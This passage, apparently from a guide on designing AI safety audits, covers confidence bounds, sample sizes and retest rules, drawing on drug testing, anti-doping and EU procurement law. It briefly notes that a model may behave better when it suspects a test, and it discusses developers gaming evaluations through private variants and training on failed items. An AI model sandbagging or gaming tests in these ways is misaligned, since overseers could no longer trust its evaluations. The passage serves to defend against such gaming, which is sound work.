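| 6 | 3% | 1.1% to 6.4% | Undecided |
| 18 | 9% | 5.4% to 13.9% | Fail |

The middle result is undecided even though the observed rate is well under the limit. A system exactly at the limit would produce a count this low one time in eight, which is too often for a rule that allows a false pass only one time in 40.

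ILAC also describes a rule with four verdicts, which splits the middle zone at the tolerance limit into "conditional pass" and "conditional fail". Under this rule, six harmful answers would earn a conditional pass. In AI auditing, the label would mislead readers into thinking that the developer has defects to repair by a deadline, when the auditor only needs more data. A developer would also be tempted to quote only the word "pass".

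If the observed rate stayed at 3%, the upper bound would fall below 5% at a little under 500 requests. With 15 harmful answers in 500, for example, it is 4.9%. The auditor would need about 300 more requests, which is cheap for a chat model with an automated grader. But the observed rate seldom stays the same. The next table gives the verdicts for three test sizes, each run once from the start, and shows how often a system with a true rate of 3% would pass. (If the auditor instead adds requests and checks the bound again after each batch, the chance of a false pass rises.)

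| Requests | Harmful answers for a pass | Undecided | Fail | Chance that a system with a true rate of 3% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 to 3 | 4 to 16 | 17 or more | 15% |
| 500 | 0 to 15 | 16 to 35 | 36 or more | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0 to 36 | 37 to 64 | 65 or more | 88% |

The 200-request test was therefore a poor choice for this developer. The developer's system is comfortably within the limit, yet the most likely verdict by far is "undecided". The auditor could have calculated this before the test, and probably should be required to.

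The auditor also has to decide whether to compare the limit with the overall rate or with the rate for each topic. Suppose all six harmful answers came from 20 requests about one topic, such as explosives. For that topic, the observed rate is 30% and the lower bound is about 12%, so the system fails on explosives while the overall result is undecided. The auditor must choose the topics before the test, since anyone who searches the results afterwards can usually find a group that looks bad.

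Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, found that averages can mislead. They trained models to work out a phone's position in a mine from distortions in the Earth's magnetic field, and repeated the training many times with identical settings. One configuration passed easily on its average result, but the worst 5% of its training runs scored less than a tenth of what guessing would. They base the decision on the result that 95% of runs exceed, because a user gets one trained model, not the average of many. An AI auditor tests one finished model, so other training runs matter less, but the same reasoning applies when a developer retrains a model and wants to keep the old verdict.

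### How much evidence a clean test provides

The three-way rule tolerates the same rate of false passes whether the harmful answers are insults or instructions for a nerve agent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, instead calculates the evidence needed from the cost of a mistake. Kaur's preprint concentrates on the clean test, in which n requests produce no harmful answer at all, and compares two hypotheses about the model. Under one, its harm rate is an unacceptable p₁. Under the other, it is an acceptable p₀, which Kaur usually sets at half of p₁. The *likelihood ratio* of the clean test is the probability of seeing it if the model is unacceptable, divided by the probability of seeing it if the model is acceptable:

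Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n

A ratio of 1 means the test provided no evidence either way, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence of safety. Kaur gives the example of using a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. The ratio is 0.77, which means a model with the higher harm rate would be 77% as likely to produce the clean result as one with the lower rate.

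How small the ratio has to be depends on the stakes. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one, and let O be the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. Releasing the model is the better choice if the odds after the test are no higher than 1/L. The test multiplies the odds by Λ, so the model can be released if Λ is no higher than τ = 1/(L × O). Solving for the number of requests gives

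n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)], which is roughly −ln τ / (p₁ − p₀) when harm is rare.

Kaur imagines a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds, which makes τ 0.01. The regulator then needs 915 clean trials if the unacceptable harm rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight public test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 items, so existing tests can support a claim about fairly common harms but are far too small for rare ones.

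Under this formula, the size of the test grows only with the logarithm of the loss ratio, so a regulator who raises the ratio from 100 to 10,000 doubles the size of the test. Requiring the harm to be 100 times rarer makes the test about 100 times as large. Two parties who disagree widely about how bad a disaster would be may therefore need tests of similar size, but they still have to agree on how rare the harm must be.

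The starting odds are easier to abuse. A developer who sets the odds that a model is unsafe at 1 to 10, rather than 1 to 1, needs only 458 clean trials instead of 915. Kaur's reporting template includes both the loss ratio and the odds, so readers can at least see them. Someone other than the developer should choose them.

Kaur's method also extends to tests with some failures. The six harmful answers in 200 are about seven times as likely if the true rate is 3% as they are if it is 6%. If the two rates were equally likely before the test, this result justifies release when an unsafe release is up to about seven times as bad as a needless delay, but not when it is 100 times as bad. The three-way rule gives a verdict of undecided in both cases. A regulator can combine the methods by using the loss ratio to set the confidence level before the test, with a stricter level for more serious harms.

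All these calculations assume independent trials, and so do the exact intervals above. Real test sets often contain many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If the auditor's 200 requests are 20 topics with ten rewordings each, a correlation of only 0.1 leaves them worth about 105 independent requests. (Kaur warns against entering that smaller number in the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a separate interval that models the correlation.)

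This can be hard to check from outside. In its report on Claude 2, for example, Anthropic counted 4 problem cases among 328 prompts, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. Users receive individual responses, so the share that are harmful matters, and Kaur points out that it can't be calculated from the published figures.

An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one campaign, which counts as a single trial but may provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. If a method of attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 1/9, and three independent failures bring the ratio well below the 0.01 that Kaur's regulator needs. If the method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one failure of the first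 method. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. To measure how often a method succeeds against unsafe models, an evaluator needs a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them. The measured rate would still be too high for a model that behaves better when it suspects a test.

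Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and the harm rates are assumed. The preprint may be most useful for planning, since an auditor can calculate before the test whether a clean result could justify a pass.

### Who sets the acceptable rate

The regulator's values enter Kaur's formula through the loss ratio. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certification scheme, modelled on aviation, based on separating value judgements from measurement. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. Engineers then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate and compare it with that probability. Levy and Perl argue that current conformity assessments mix value judgements with measurement.

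The second stage uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA makes small random changes to one input, records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time, and checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, transforming them if necessary. It then calculates the probability that a random change would push confidence in a wrong answer over a set threshold. gRoMA averages this probability over many randomly chosen inputs and adds an error margin. On small networks of about 300 neurons, where an exact calculation is possible, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true values.

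The tools suit a braking system better than a safeguard test. They were designed for accidental failures and come with no claims about deliberate attacks, which a safeguard test simulates. Levy and Perl also concede that the assumption of a normal distribution doesn't hold for every type of input. The error margin in gRoMA comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which makes it much wider than necessary when failures are rare. Applied directly to 6 harmful answers in 200, the inequality gives an upper bound of nearly 13%, about twice the exact bound.

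Levy and Perl's two-stage structure is more useful for AI auditing than their tools. A certificate is meaningful only relative to a published acceptable failure probability, and a new test against the same probability and inputs can confirm or overturn it. But Levy and Perl allow only pass and fail. A system gets no certificate if the upper bound on its failure probability exceeds the acceptable level, whether because the system is dangerous or because the test was too small. That may be a reasonable basis for refusing approval, but it would treat the result with 6 harmful answers the same as the result with 18, even though the first developer needs a larger test and the second needs better safeguards.

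The comparison with aviation also has a limit, because aviation certification relies on more than test results. For a function such as flight control, the standard that Levy and Perl cite allows a failure probability of one in a billion per hour of operation. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. Certification therefore also relies on control over how engineers develop the software, from the first requirement to the finished code. Auditors of catastrophic AI risks will need other kinds of evidence for the same reason.

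### A good number without a pass

Incomplete evidence, like sampling error, can be grounds for a third verdict. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) reports a case in which a reassuring number was not enough for a pass because the evidence behind it was incomplete. Tan analysed the strength of a wing spar, the beam that runs along an aircraft wing. An AI model wrote the program that generated the spar's shape, and conventional software calculated the stresses. Before the run, Tan fixed the criteria, the tools and the acceptance rules.

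The software divides the spar into small elements, and a finer division should give a more accurate stress. The criteria therefore required the stress to be below the permitted value and to change by no more than 5% between the medium and the fine division. In the flange, one part of the spar, the fine division gave a stress of 246.5 megapascals, 53% of the permitted 469. But the medium division had given 182.6, so the calculated stress was still rising steeply as the elements got smaller. The evaluation software returned "not converged" for all four stress criteria, and the final verdict was "adjudicate", which means that an engineer has to decide. The buckling criterion passed in the same run because its result was both favourable and stable.

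Tan then found that stress in the interior of the flange had barely changed. The instability seemed to come from the ends, including the tip, which the rule didn't account for. Tan could plausibly have argued for a pass on this basis, but recorded the finding, left the verdict alone and reserved any improved rule for a future run. If the criteria had been open to revision, it would have been very tempting to exclude the tip, and doing so might even have been correct. The study is a single case run by its author, who also made the final judgements, so it shows that the procedure can work but not that it leads to better decisions. An AI auditor would need someone independent to make those judgements.

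Capability tests can have a similar gap in evidence. A score below the danger limit may still be rising at the highest budget tested, as scores were in UK AISI's simulated networks. Such a score has not converged, even if its confidence interval is narrow. An auditor could declare in advance that a low score counts as a pass only if it rises by less than, say, 5% when the budget doubles. A model that scored half the limit but was still improving faster than that would be marked undecided.

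### The risk of endless delay

A developer can object, with some justification, that an undecided verdict gives a nervous auditor an excuse never to decide. In the 200-request test, a system with a true rate of 3% ends up undecided about 85% of the time, and each further round of testing takes time during which competitors may release their own models. The BSI standard *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* contains no rules for acting on an inconclusive result.

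However, the results would be just as uncertain without the third verdict. A bare threshold would turn many undecided results into passes, including about a third of the tests of a system with a true rate of 6%. A strict two-way rule would turn them into failures, so developers would be penalized for the auditor's small sample. The objection does justify limiting how long a result can stay undecided.

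Part of the solution is to make the first test large enough. Regulators of measuring instruments often limit the test's uncertainty instead of leaving each laboratory to add its own guard band. ILAC notes that for liquid meters, this uncertainty must be less than one-fifth of the meter's maximum permitted error. If an AI regulator applied the same fraction to the 5% limit, the margin of error would have to be below one percentage point, which takes about 1,900 requests. Results between roughly 4% and 6% would still be undecided, but a system with a true rate of 3% would almost always pass.

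Auditors can also fix the number of rounds in advance. iTeh Standards' *Statistical methods* describes a two-stage procedure from the same conformity standard, with the second stage meant to reduce the risk of a wrong decision. Tan's study similarly allowed the model at most three attempts to write an acceptable program. If all three failed, an engineer would write it, and if that failed too, the work would stop and the failure would be recorded. The first program passed, so Tan never needed the later steps.

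Neither measure helps when a system's true rate is almost exactly at the limit, because no realistic sample will put the whole interval on one side of the limit. The rule therefore also needs a default verdict for when the last round ends without a decision.

Extra data can also be too expensive, as with the long tasks METR would need to narrow its time-horizon estimates. For very rare harms, the 92,097 independent trials in Kaur's example may be impossible to run. Kaur recommends that evaluators in this position stop asking for larger benchmarks, state that a clean result can't certify the category, and name the other evidence they rely on. The auditor can check whether enough trials are feasible before testing starts, so the developer doesn't have to wait through repeated rounds of a test it could never have passed.

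## Repeating a test after a failed or unclear result

A developer whose model narrowly fails a test will usually ask for another attempt, and sometimes the auditor should agree. A *retest* repeats the test on the same version of the system under the same protocol, so it adds evidence about a result that chance may have distorted. But it also gives an unsafe system another opportunity to pass by luck.

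### Three attempts at the same test

If the only rule for the 200-request safeguard test is that 10 or fewer harmful answers is a pass, a system with a true harmful-answer rate of about 6.8%, well over the 5% limit, passes about 20% of the time. If the developer can take the test three times and keep the best result, the system fails only if it fails all three, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Its chance of passing therefore rises to about 49%, and with ten attempts it would be 89%.

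Retesting does harm when the developer discards the first result and reports only the second, because evidence against the system then looks like evidence in its favour. A system with a true rate of 3% passes a single test 96% of the time, almost five times as often as the 6.8% system, so a pass alone is evidence for the lower rate. But the 3% system fails once and then passes only about 4% of the time, compared with 16% for the 6.8% system, so a fail followed by a pass is evidence for the higher rate.

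The table compares ways of reaching a verdict. In every row except the first, the auditor runs the test three times, with new requests each time.

| Rule | Chance that the 6.8% system passes | Chance that the 3% system passes |
|---|---|---|
| One run only | 20% | 96% |
| Any one of three runs passes | 49% | Over 99% |
| At least two of three pass | 10% | Over 99% |
| All three pass | Under 1% | 88% |
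| Pool the runs: 30 or fewer in 600 | 5% | Over 99% |

Fixing the number of runs at three doesn't help if the system needs to pass only one of them. The auditor also has to decide in advance how to combine the results. Pooling works well because it uses the number of harmful answers in each run. A run with 11 harmful answers and a run with 30 are both failures, but the first is much weaker evidence against the system.

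An auditor may still want to stop early when a system is clearly safe. A *sequential test* allows this by dividing the permitted error among the points at which the auditor checks the results. The three-verdict rule allows a 2.5% chance of a false pass. If the auditor checks after 200, 400 and 600 requests, the simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, allows a third of that error at each check. The system then passes with 2 or fewer harmful answers in the first 200, 9 or fewer in 400, or 17 or fewer in 600. A single test of 600 requests would have allowed 19. The stricter threshold keeps the overall chance of a false pass below 2.5% despite the two early checks.

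These figures assume new requests in every run, since more answers to the same 200 would add little information.

### Retests of medicines

Drug manufacturers have a strong incentive to retest, because a failed batch is expensive. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, gives its advice in *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), the current version of its guidance on chemical tests that fall outside the permitted range. The guidance isn't binding, though regulations do require manufacturers to investigate every such result. The procedure has five steps:

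1. The laboratory looks for its own mistakes first. The analyst keeps the prepared samples, and a supervisor checks the method, raw data, calculations, instruments and chemicals without assuming a cause.
2. If there is clear evidence of a laboratory error, the laboratory invalidates the result and a retest replaces it. The original data stay on file with an explanation.
3. If there isn't, the manufacturer opens a full investigation, including a review of production. Any retests follow a written plan that sets their maximum number and the point at which testing ends. Often someone other than the original analyst should do some of them.
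4. The laboratory doesn't average the failing result with the retests.
5. The laboratory reports every result, and the manufacturer's quality unit considers all of them before it releases or rejects the batch.

FDA inspectors have found firms that repeated tests until one passed and then ignored the failures, a practice the agency calls "testing into compliance". The agency also objects to averaging results when the average hides a problem. Suppose a medicine must contain 90% to 110% of the stated dose. If the first test gives 89% and two retests give 90% and 91%, the average of 90% passes, but the retests tend to confirm that the dose is too low. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% also average 90%, but they vary so much that the measurements may be unreliable.

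The ban on averaging does not rule out pooling here. The FDA expects every application of an official test to meet the specification, whereas the 5% limit applies to a rate across many requests, and a pooled count keeps every failure. The warning about variation still applies. Runs with 2, 3 and 25 harmful answers total 30, which just passes under the pooled rule, but chance would almost never produce such a spread. The auditor should report each run separately and find out what went wrong in the third.

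A batch with an unexplained failure isn't always rejected. In the FDA's example, the first result is 89.5 and seven retests fall between 98.8 and 99.1. The laboratory finds no error, and neither the production records nor the batch's other tests show a problem. The quality unit might then conclude that the first result was wrong and release the batch, although the FDA tells it to err on the side of caution.

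### The Barr ruling

The main court ruling behind this approach is *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, decided in February 1993 by the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey. The government argued that one failing result should be enough to reject a batch unless the laboratory could invalidate that result. Barr, a drug manufacturer, had a more lenient rule. When it couldn't explain a failure, two more analysts retested the sample, and Barr released the batch if both retests passed and the average of all three results was within limits.

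Judge Alfred Wolin rejected both positions. He called the government's approach "extreme", since one bad tablet in a million could condemn a batch. He also ruled out Barr's fixed two-out-of-three procedure, because the right amount of retesting depends on the history of the product and the batch. He held that retesting may begin only once an investigation is under way, and that its end point must be set in advance. In a footnote, he added that 3 passes in 4 or 5 in 6 can't overcome a failure, but "possibly 7 of 8" can. The FDA's later example also uses 7 passes in 8.

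The FDA soon wrote parts of the ruling into its guide for laboratory inspections, according to *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*, a trade report from Pink Sheet. BioPharm International, another trade publication, complains that "peculiar judicial conclusions" and the FDA's response turned a minor problem into a major one, but agrees that repeating tests until one passes is the worst abuse.

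AI auditors shouldn't copy the seven-in-eight figure, which comes from an FDA inspector's testimony and has no calculation behind it. In the safeguard test, seven retests would take 1,400 more requests, and a system with a true rate of 3% that had failed by bad luck would pass all seven only about 75% of the time. Pooling the same requests would give a much better verdict. The investigation before the retest and the fixed stopping point are worth copying.

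The distinction between a retest and a *resample* also needs adjusting for AI tests. In drug testing, a retest uses the material already collected, while a resample uses other units from the batch. The court was suspicious of resampling unless there was evidence that the first sample was unrepresentative. Retesting works well for a chemical sample because the material is well mixed, so the laboratory can use it to check its own work. A list of 200 requests is not well mixed, since another list might contain more of the topics on which the model fails. Sending the same requests again can reveal a temporary fault, but the auditor needs new ones to find out whether the original selection was unrepresentative by chance. The auditor should state in the plan, before testing begins, how to draw the new requests.

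The judge also noted that when a drug test measures variation between tablets, passing and failing results don't contradict each other. Similarly, if a model must never give instructions for a nerve agent and does so once, a refusal on the next attempt doesn't cancel the failure, because a user can also try again. If the model complies one time in ten and the attempts are independent, a user who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of getting the instructions.

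### A sealed second sample

Anti-doping authorities protect athletes by splitting each sample into two bottles, A and B, and testing A first. *About Results Management*, from SEARADO, a regional anti-doping organisation in South-East Asia, lists three possible results: negative, adverse and atypical. A laboratory may report an *atypical finding* when a substance that the body also makes naturally is outside its normal range. This resembles an ambiguous AI result, since the measurement may be correct and still have an innocent cause.

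If the authority drops such a finding, WADA's *2027 International Standard for Results Management (ISRM)*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires it to send a reasoned decision to the anti-doping organisations that have a right of appeal. AI auditors could adopt this rule with little effort. An auditor who decides that a suspicious result was harmless would have to write down why, and someone else could challenge the decision.

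According to SEARADO's *Adverse Analytical Finding (AAF)*, after an adverse finding the anti-doping authority checks whether the athlete has a medical exemption and whether the collection and analysis followed procedure. If neither explains the finding, the athlete can have the B sample analysed and can attend the analysis or send a representative. Under the 2027 standard, any provisional suspension based on the presence of the substance ends if the second analysis doesn't confirm the first. The authority may keep the athlete suspended on other grounds, such as evidence of use.

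An equivalent rule for AI would reject a system only if it failed two independent tests. The 3% system would then be rejected by bad luck less than 0.2% of the time, compared with 4% for one test. But the 6.8% system would pass 36% of the time, up from 20%. Like guarded rejection, this rule is better suited to deciding whether to fine a developer than whether to release a dangerous model.

Keeping a sealed second sample, as anti-doping testers do, is still a good idea. An auditor could draw 400 requests at the start, use 200 and lock the rest away with a frozen copy of the model. Nobody could then choose the second set in light of the first result. The developer could watch the second run, as an athlete can watch the second sample being tested, without seeing the requests beforehand. WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code 2021* also limits who can order further analysis of a stored sample to the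 organisation that collected it, WADA, or another authority with permission from one of them. In an AI audit, the developer could ask for the second run, but only the auditor could order it.

### Private attempts at Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of repeated attempts in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method, converts the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test several private variants and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models, or 43 including the separate leaderboard for images, and they counted 10 from Google.

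To measure the benefit, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them. The paper also simulates the gain from private testing, but its figures are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20.

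LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any provider could test private variants, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that the simulated gains depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. It also noted that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since LMArena operates the leaderboard and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters models on it.

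LMArena is right that the two intervals overlap, but that doesn't answer the criticism. The copies were identical, so the 17-point difference was noise, and a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise. With intervals that wide, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena's lower estimate is compatible with this if its models collected more votes. On these figures, the simulated 100-point gain looks too large for chance alone, but a company can gain more if its models differ in quality and it chooses a better one.

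Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out the rules as of April 2026. Companies can still test several unreleased variants and withdraw them, but a model tested this way keeps a preliminary score until it has collected enough new votes after release. This removes most of the benefit of luck, because the new votes played no part in choosing the model. Once testing of a publicly released model has begun, nobody can stop it.

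A safety auditor could use the same two rules. Developers will test their models privately many times, and auditors shouldn't discourage this. But auditors should base the verdict on new test items that weren't used to choose the model version, in a run that the developer can't withdraw.

### When the developer has repaired the system

After a failure, the developer may add a filter or train the model further. The next test then covers a different system, so the auditor shouldn't pool its results with the old ones. The auditor also shouldn't base a pass on reused test items.

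Suppose a system gives 18 harmful answers in 200, and the developer trains it to refuse those 18 requests. If the model learns only these cases, it will score 0 in 200 on the old test, with a 95% interval for its true rate that ends at 1.8%, but its rate on new requests will still be 9%. This is a form of contamination, and it can happen unintentionally because engineers naturally start with the failures they can see.

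An experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how much training on similar material can raise a test score. They trained versions of a model with different shares of Chatbot Arena data. The win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training data. The training had limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that a 500-item test graded by a language model is weak evidence about its live leaderboard. That objection is fair against the paper's claim about rankings, but many safety auditors use fixed, automatically graded tests like this one.

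The auditor can still use the old items to check that the repair worked on the known failures. If the repaired system fails them again, it isn't ready for a new test. If it passes, the auditor should draw new requests on the same topics, with extra ones close to the original failures, and count the extra ones separately so they don't distort the overall rate.

A developer that repeatedly repairs and retests a system can eventually get a pass by chance. If ten versions are no better than the original and each has a 20% chance of passing, at least one will probably pass, even if each is tested on new items. The developer should therefore state what it changed and why the change should reduce the failures. If it can't, the auditor should treat the next test as a retest of the same system and count the earlier failure. For later versions, the auditor can also divide the permitted probability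 of a false pass among the attempts, as in a sequential test.

In the Barr ruling, Judge Wolin accepted that manufacturers might occasionally remix a faulty blend and test it again, but he thought that frequent remixing often showed a faulty production process and cast doubt even on batches that had passed. A developer whose safeguards need a new patch after every test may have the same problem.

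### What to log

These rules work only if the auditor knows how many runs took place. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep full logs, to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all settings, and to label each run as debugging, development or final.

The auditor should apply that last label before the run starts. Otherwise, someone can reclassify a disappointing final run as debugging. The log should also include unfinished runs, with the reason for stopping and how much of the result was visible at the time. A useful FDA rule is that an analyst who notices an obvious mistake, such as a spilled sample, documents it immediately and doesn't finish the test just to see the result. For a retest, the log should add who asked for it, the suspected fault and the plan that allowed it.

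A version name alone isn't enough to show that a repeat test used the same model. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was a version customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Where possible, the auditor should record a digital fingerprint of the model's files and of any filters around it. If the developer provides only remote access, its written confirmation that nothing has changed is weaker evidence than a fingerprint but stronger than a version name.

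### When a retest is justified

The decision depends on what the auditor has found and on what the plan said before the first run.

| Situation | What to run | What happens to the first result |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor documents a fault that could have caused the result | The affected part again, after fixing the fault | Stays in the log but doesn't count |
| The result is undecided because the sample was small, and the plan allows more data | New items, up to the planned maximum | Counts, together with the new data |
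| The system failed and the auditor has found no fault | Only what the plan already allows | Counts |
| The system did something that the criteria forbid outright | Nothing that could reverse the verdict | Stands |
| The developer has changed the system | A new test with new items | Stands for the old version |

The first row is the easiest to abuse, because almost every complex test has some fault. A fault justifies a repeat only if it could explain the result. For example, a grader that misses harmful answers can't explain a high count of them. As with faulty tasks, the auditor should also check the runs that passed for the same fault and repeat any it affected.

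A suspiciously good result can also justify a retest. The FDA advises caution over a result that is low but still within specification, and an AI auditor has similar reason for caution when a count is far below the developer's own figures or when the evaluator may have tested the wrong version. The developer should get the same notice and written reasons as after a failure, and every other developer should get a retest on the same terms.

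## When to ask the developer for clarification

An auditor can sometimes settle a doubt by asking the developer instead of running another test. If the model version in a log differs from the one in the contract, the developer may be able to explain the difference in a short email. A *clarification* is an explanation or existing document that the developer supplies after the result, without changing the tested system. If the developer sends a stricter filter along with its explanation, the auditor may pass a system that nobody has tested.

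Public buyers have a similar problem when a bid arrives with a missing document or a wrong date. If they reject the bid, taxpayers may lose the best offer over a clerical mistake, but if they allow corrections, the bidder may use them to improve the offer. Piasta (2018) describes one such abuse in *Clarifying and supplementing tenders in EU public procurement law*, a set of training slides for Serbia's procurement office. A bidder pretends to forget a figure, learns its rivals' prices, and then fills in the highest price that would still win.

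A developer could exploit a vague safety framework by waiting for the test result before clarifying what the framework means. Suppose the framework limits harmful answers to 5% but doesn't specify whether to count answers that an outside filter blocks before the user sees them. If the model passes only when blocked answers are excluded, the developer could claim that it always meant to exclude them.

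### When a public buyer has to ask

The current European rule is Article 56(3) of *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014). If a bidder's information is or appears to be incomplete or wrong, or if documents are missing, the buyer may ask the bidder to "submit, supplement, clarify or complete" the material within an appropriate time. The request must respect equal treatment and transparency, and national law may restrict the buyer's power to make it. *Possibilities for subsequent demands*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes the article as codifying earlier rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, so those rulings are the best source on its limits.

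A buyer sometimes has a duty to ask, even though the article uses the word "may". In 2002 the European Commission was buying navigation equipment for ports. Bids had to stay valid for 90 days after the deadline of 29 April, and Tideland Signal wrote that its bid was valid for 90 days, until 28 July. The Commission then moved the deadline to 11 June and returned the bids unopened. Tideland resubmitted the same papers with the old date, and the Commission rejected them because the bid now had to be valid until September.

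In *Tideland Signal Ltd v Commission of the European Communities* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance annulled the Commission's rejection of Tideland's bid. Tideland had accepted the 90-day requirement in two other places, and the date in its bid matched the original deadline exactly, so the Commission's evaluation committee should have realised that the date was probably an oversight. The committee could also have demanded an answer within 24 hours. The court held that a committee with this power must normally use it when an ambiguity "probably has a simple explanation" and is easy to resolve. The committee doesn't have to ask about every ambiguity, and it must reject a bid if it has no quick and efficient way to find out what the bid means.

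Ten years later the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *SAG ELV Slovensko a.s. and Others v Úrad pre verejné obstarávanie* (2012), ruled out a general duty to ask. A company owned by the Slovak state, seeking a contractor to collect motorway tolls, had asked two groups of companies to explain technical points and their very low prices, and then excluded both. The Court held that the directive then in force did not oblige a buyer to seek clarification of a bid that is imprecise or misses the technical requirements. It reasoned that bidders are responsible for writing clearly, and that a private exchange with one of them can look like a secret negotiation. However, the buyer must ask about an abnormally low price, clearly enough to let the bidder show that its offer is genuine.

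The two rulings are compatible. Tideland's case was decided on the duty of good administration. The tender rules expressly allowed questions, and the bid itself more or less contained the answer. The Slovak case was about what the directive required of national buyers when a bid was unclear or didn't meet the specification.

The Court also set conditions for buyers that choose to ask:

- The buyer sends its request in writing, and only after looking at all the bids.
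- The request covers every part of the bid that is imprecise or doesn't comply. The buyer can't later reject the bid because of an unclear part that it never asked about.
- Bidders in the same situation get equivalent requests.
- The answer may explain the bid or correct an obvious error, but it must not amount to a new bid.

Piasta describes two further cases that show why it matters whether the buyer can work out the intended answer from the bid. In *Adia Interim*, the buyer could see that a bidder had made a systematic calculation error but couldn't tell exactly what it was. The bidder had no right to correct the error, because any contact with the buyer might have let the bidder adjust its price. In *Antwerpse Bouwwerken*, a bidder left out the price of one item but had priced an identically worded item elsewhere in the same estimate. The court held that a bid is not incomplete if the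 buyer can deduce the missing price with certainty.

Accepting a developer's answer is fairly safe if evidence that existed before the auditor asked the question confirms it, and much riskier if the developer is the only source.

### What a late answer may contain

In the next dispute, Denmark's education ministry was choosing operators for seven careers guidance centres, and two applicants left out their latest balance sheets, which they should have sent. Manova, a rival, challenged the contracts they won. Sanchez-Graells (2013), in *CJEU flexibilises treatment of formally non-compliant bids in public procurement (C-336/12)*, quotes the Court's ruling that a buyer may ask for a document describing the applicant's situation if the document "can be objectively shown to pre-date" the deadline. A published balance sheet meets this test because the applicant can't rewrite it afterwards. The buyer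 may not ask for a document whose absence leads to rejection under the buyer's own terms.

The Court applied that exception strictly in *Cartiera dell'Adda*. A bidder for a waste-paper contract had left out a sworn statement that its technical director had no criminal record. The bidder explained that it had named the man by mistake, that he was only a board member, and that he could have made the statement anyway. Under the tender terms, a missing statement meant exclusion unless the defect was purely formal. The Court held that a buyer who considers the omission more than formal must follow its own terms and exclude the bidder. The buyer had also excluded the only other bidder, so it had to start the tender again.

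A clause such as "a missing incident log means failure" prevents the auditor from accepting a good explanation for the missing log. People who draft audit criteria should therefore make failure automatic only for documents whose absence would justify it in every case.

In *Esaprojekt*, a company bidding to supply hospital computer systems in Poland listed too little experience. When the buyer let it add to its documents, it relied on work done by another company. The Court treated this as closer to a new bid than to a clarification. The Advocate General, who advises the judges, compared a bid to a snapshot taken at the deadline. The buyer may zoom in on a blurry detail only if it is already in the picture.

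The closest case to an AI test is *Archus and Gama*. Two companies bidding jointly to digitise documents had to attach a sample of microfilm, which the buyer would mark as satisfactory or not. After the deadline they asked to replace their sample, saying they had sent the wrong one. According to Piasta, the Court allowed corrections only if they don't substantially amend the bid, and ruled that a request for documents can't be used to submit what is in effect a new bid. A developer that fails a test and then says it supplied the wrong checkpoint is in the same position. It may be telling the truth, and the auditor may have good reason to test the right checkpoint, but that is a new test and the first result stays on file.

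The 2014 directive uses broader words than the old one, including "submit", but it doesn't seem to have removed these limits. In *UAB „Klaipėdos regiono atliekų tvarkymo centras“ v UAB „Ecoservice Klaipėda“ and Others* (2021), a case about a Lithuanian waste-collection contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a buyer may let the winner supplement or clarify its bid only if doing so complies with Article 56(3), and in particular with equal treatment.

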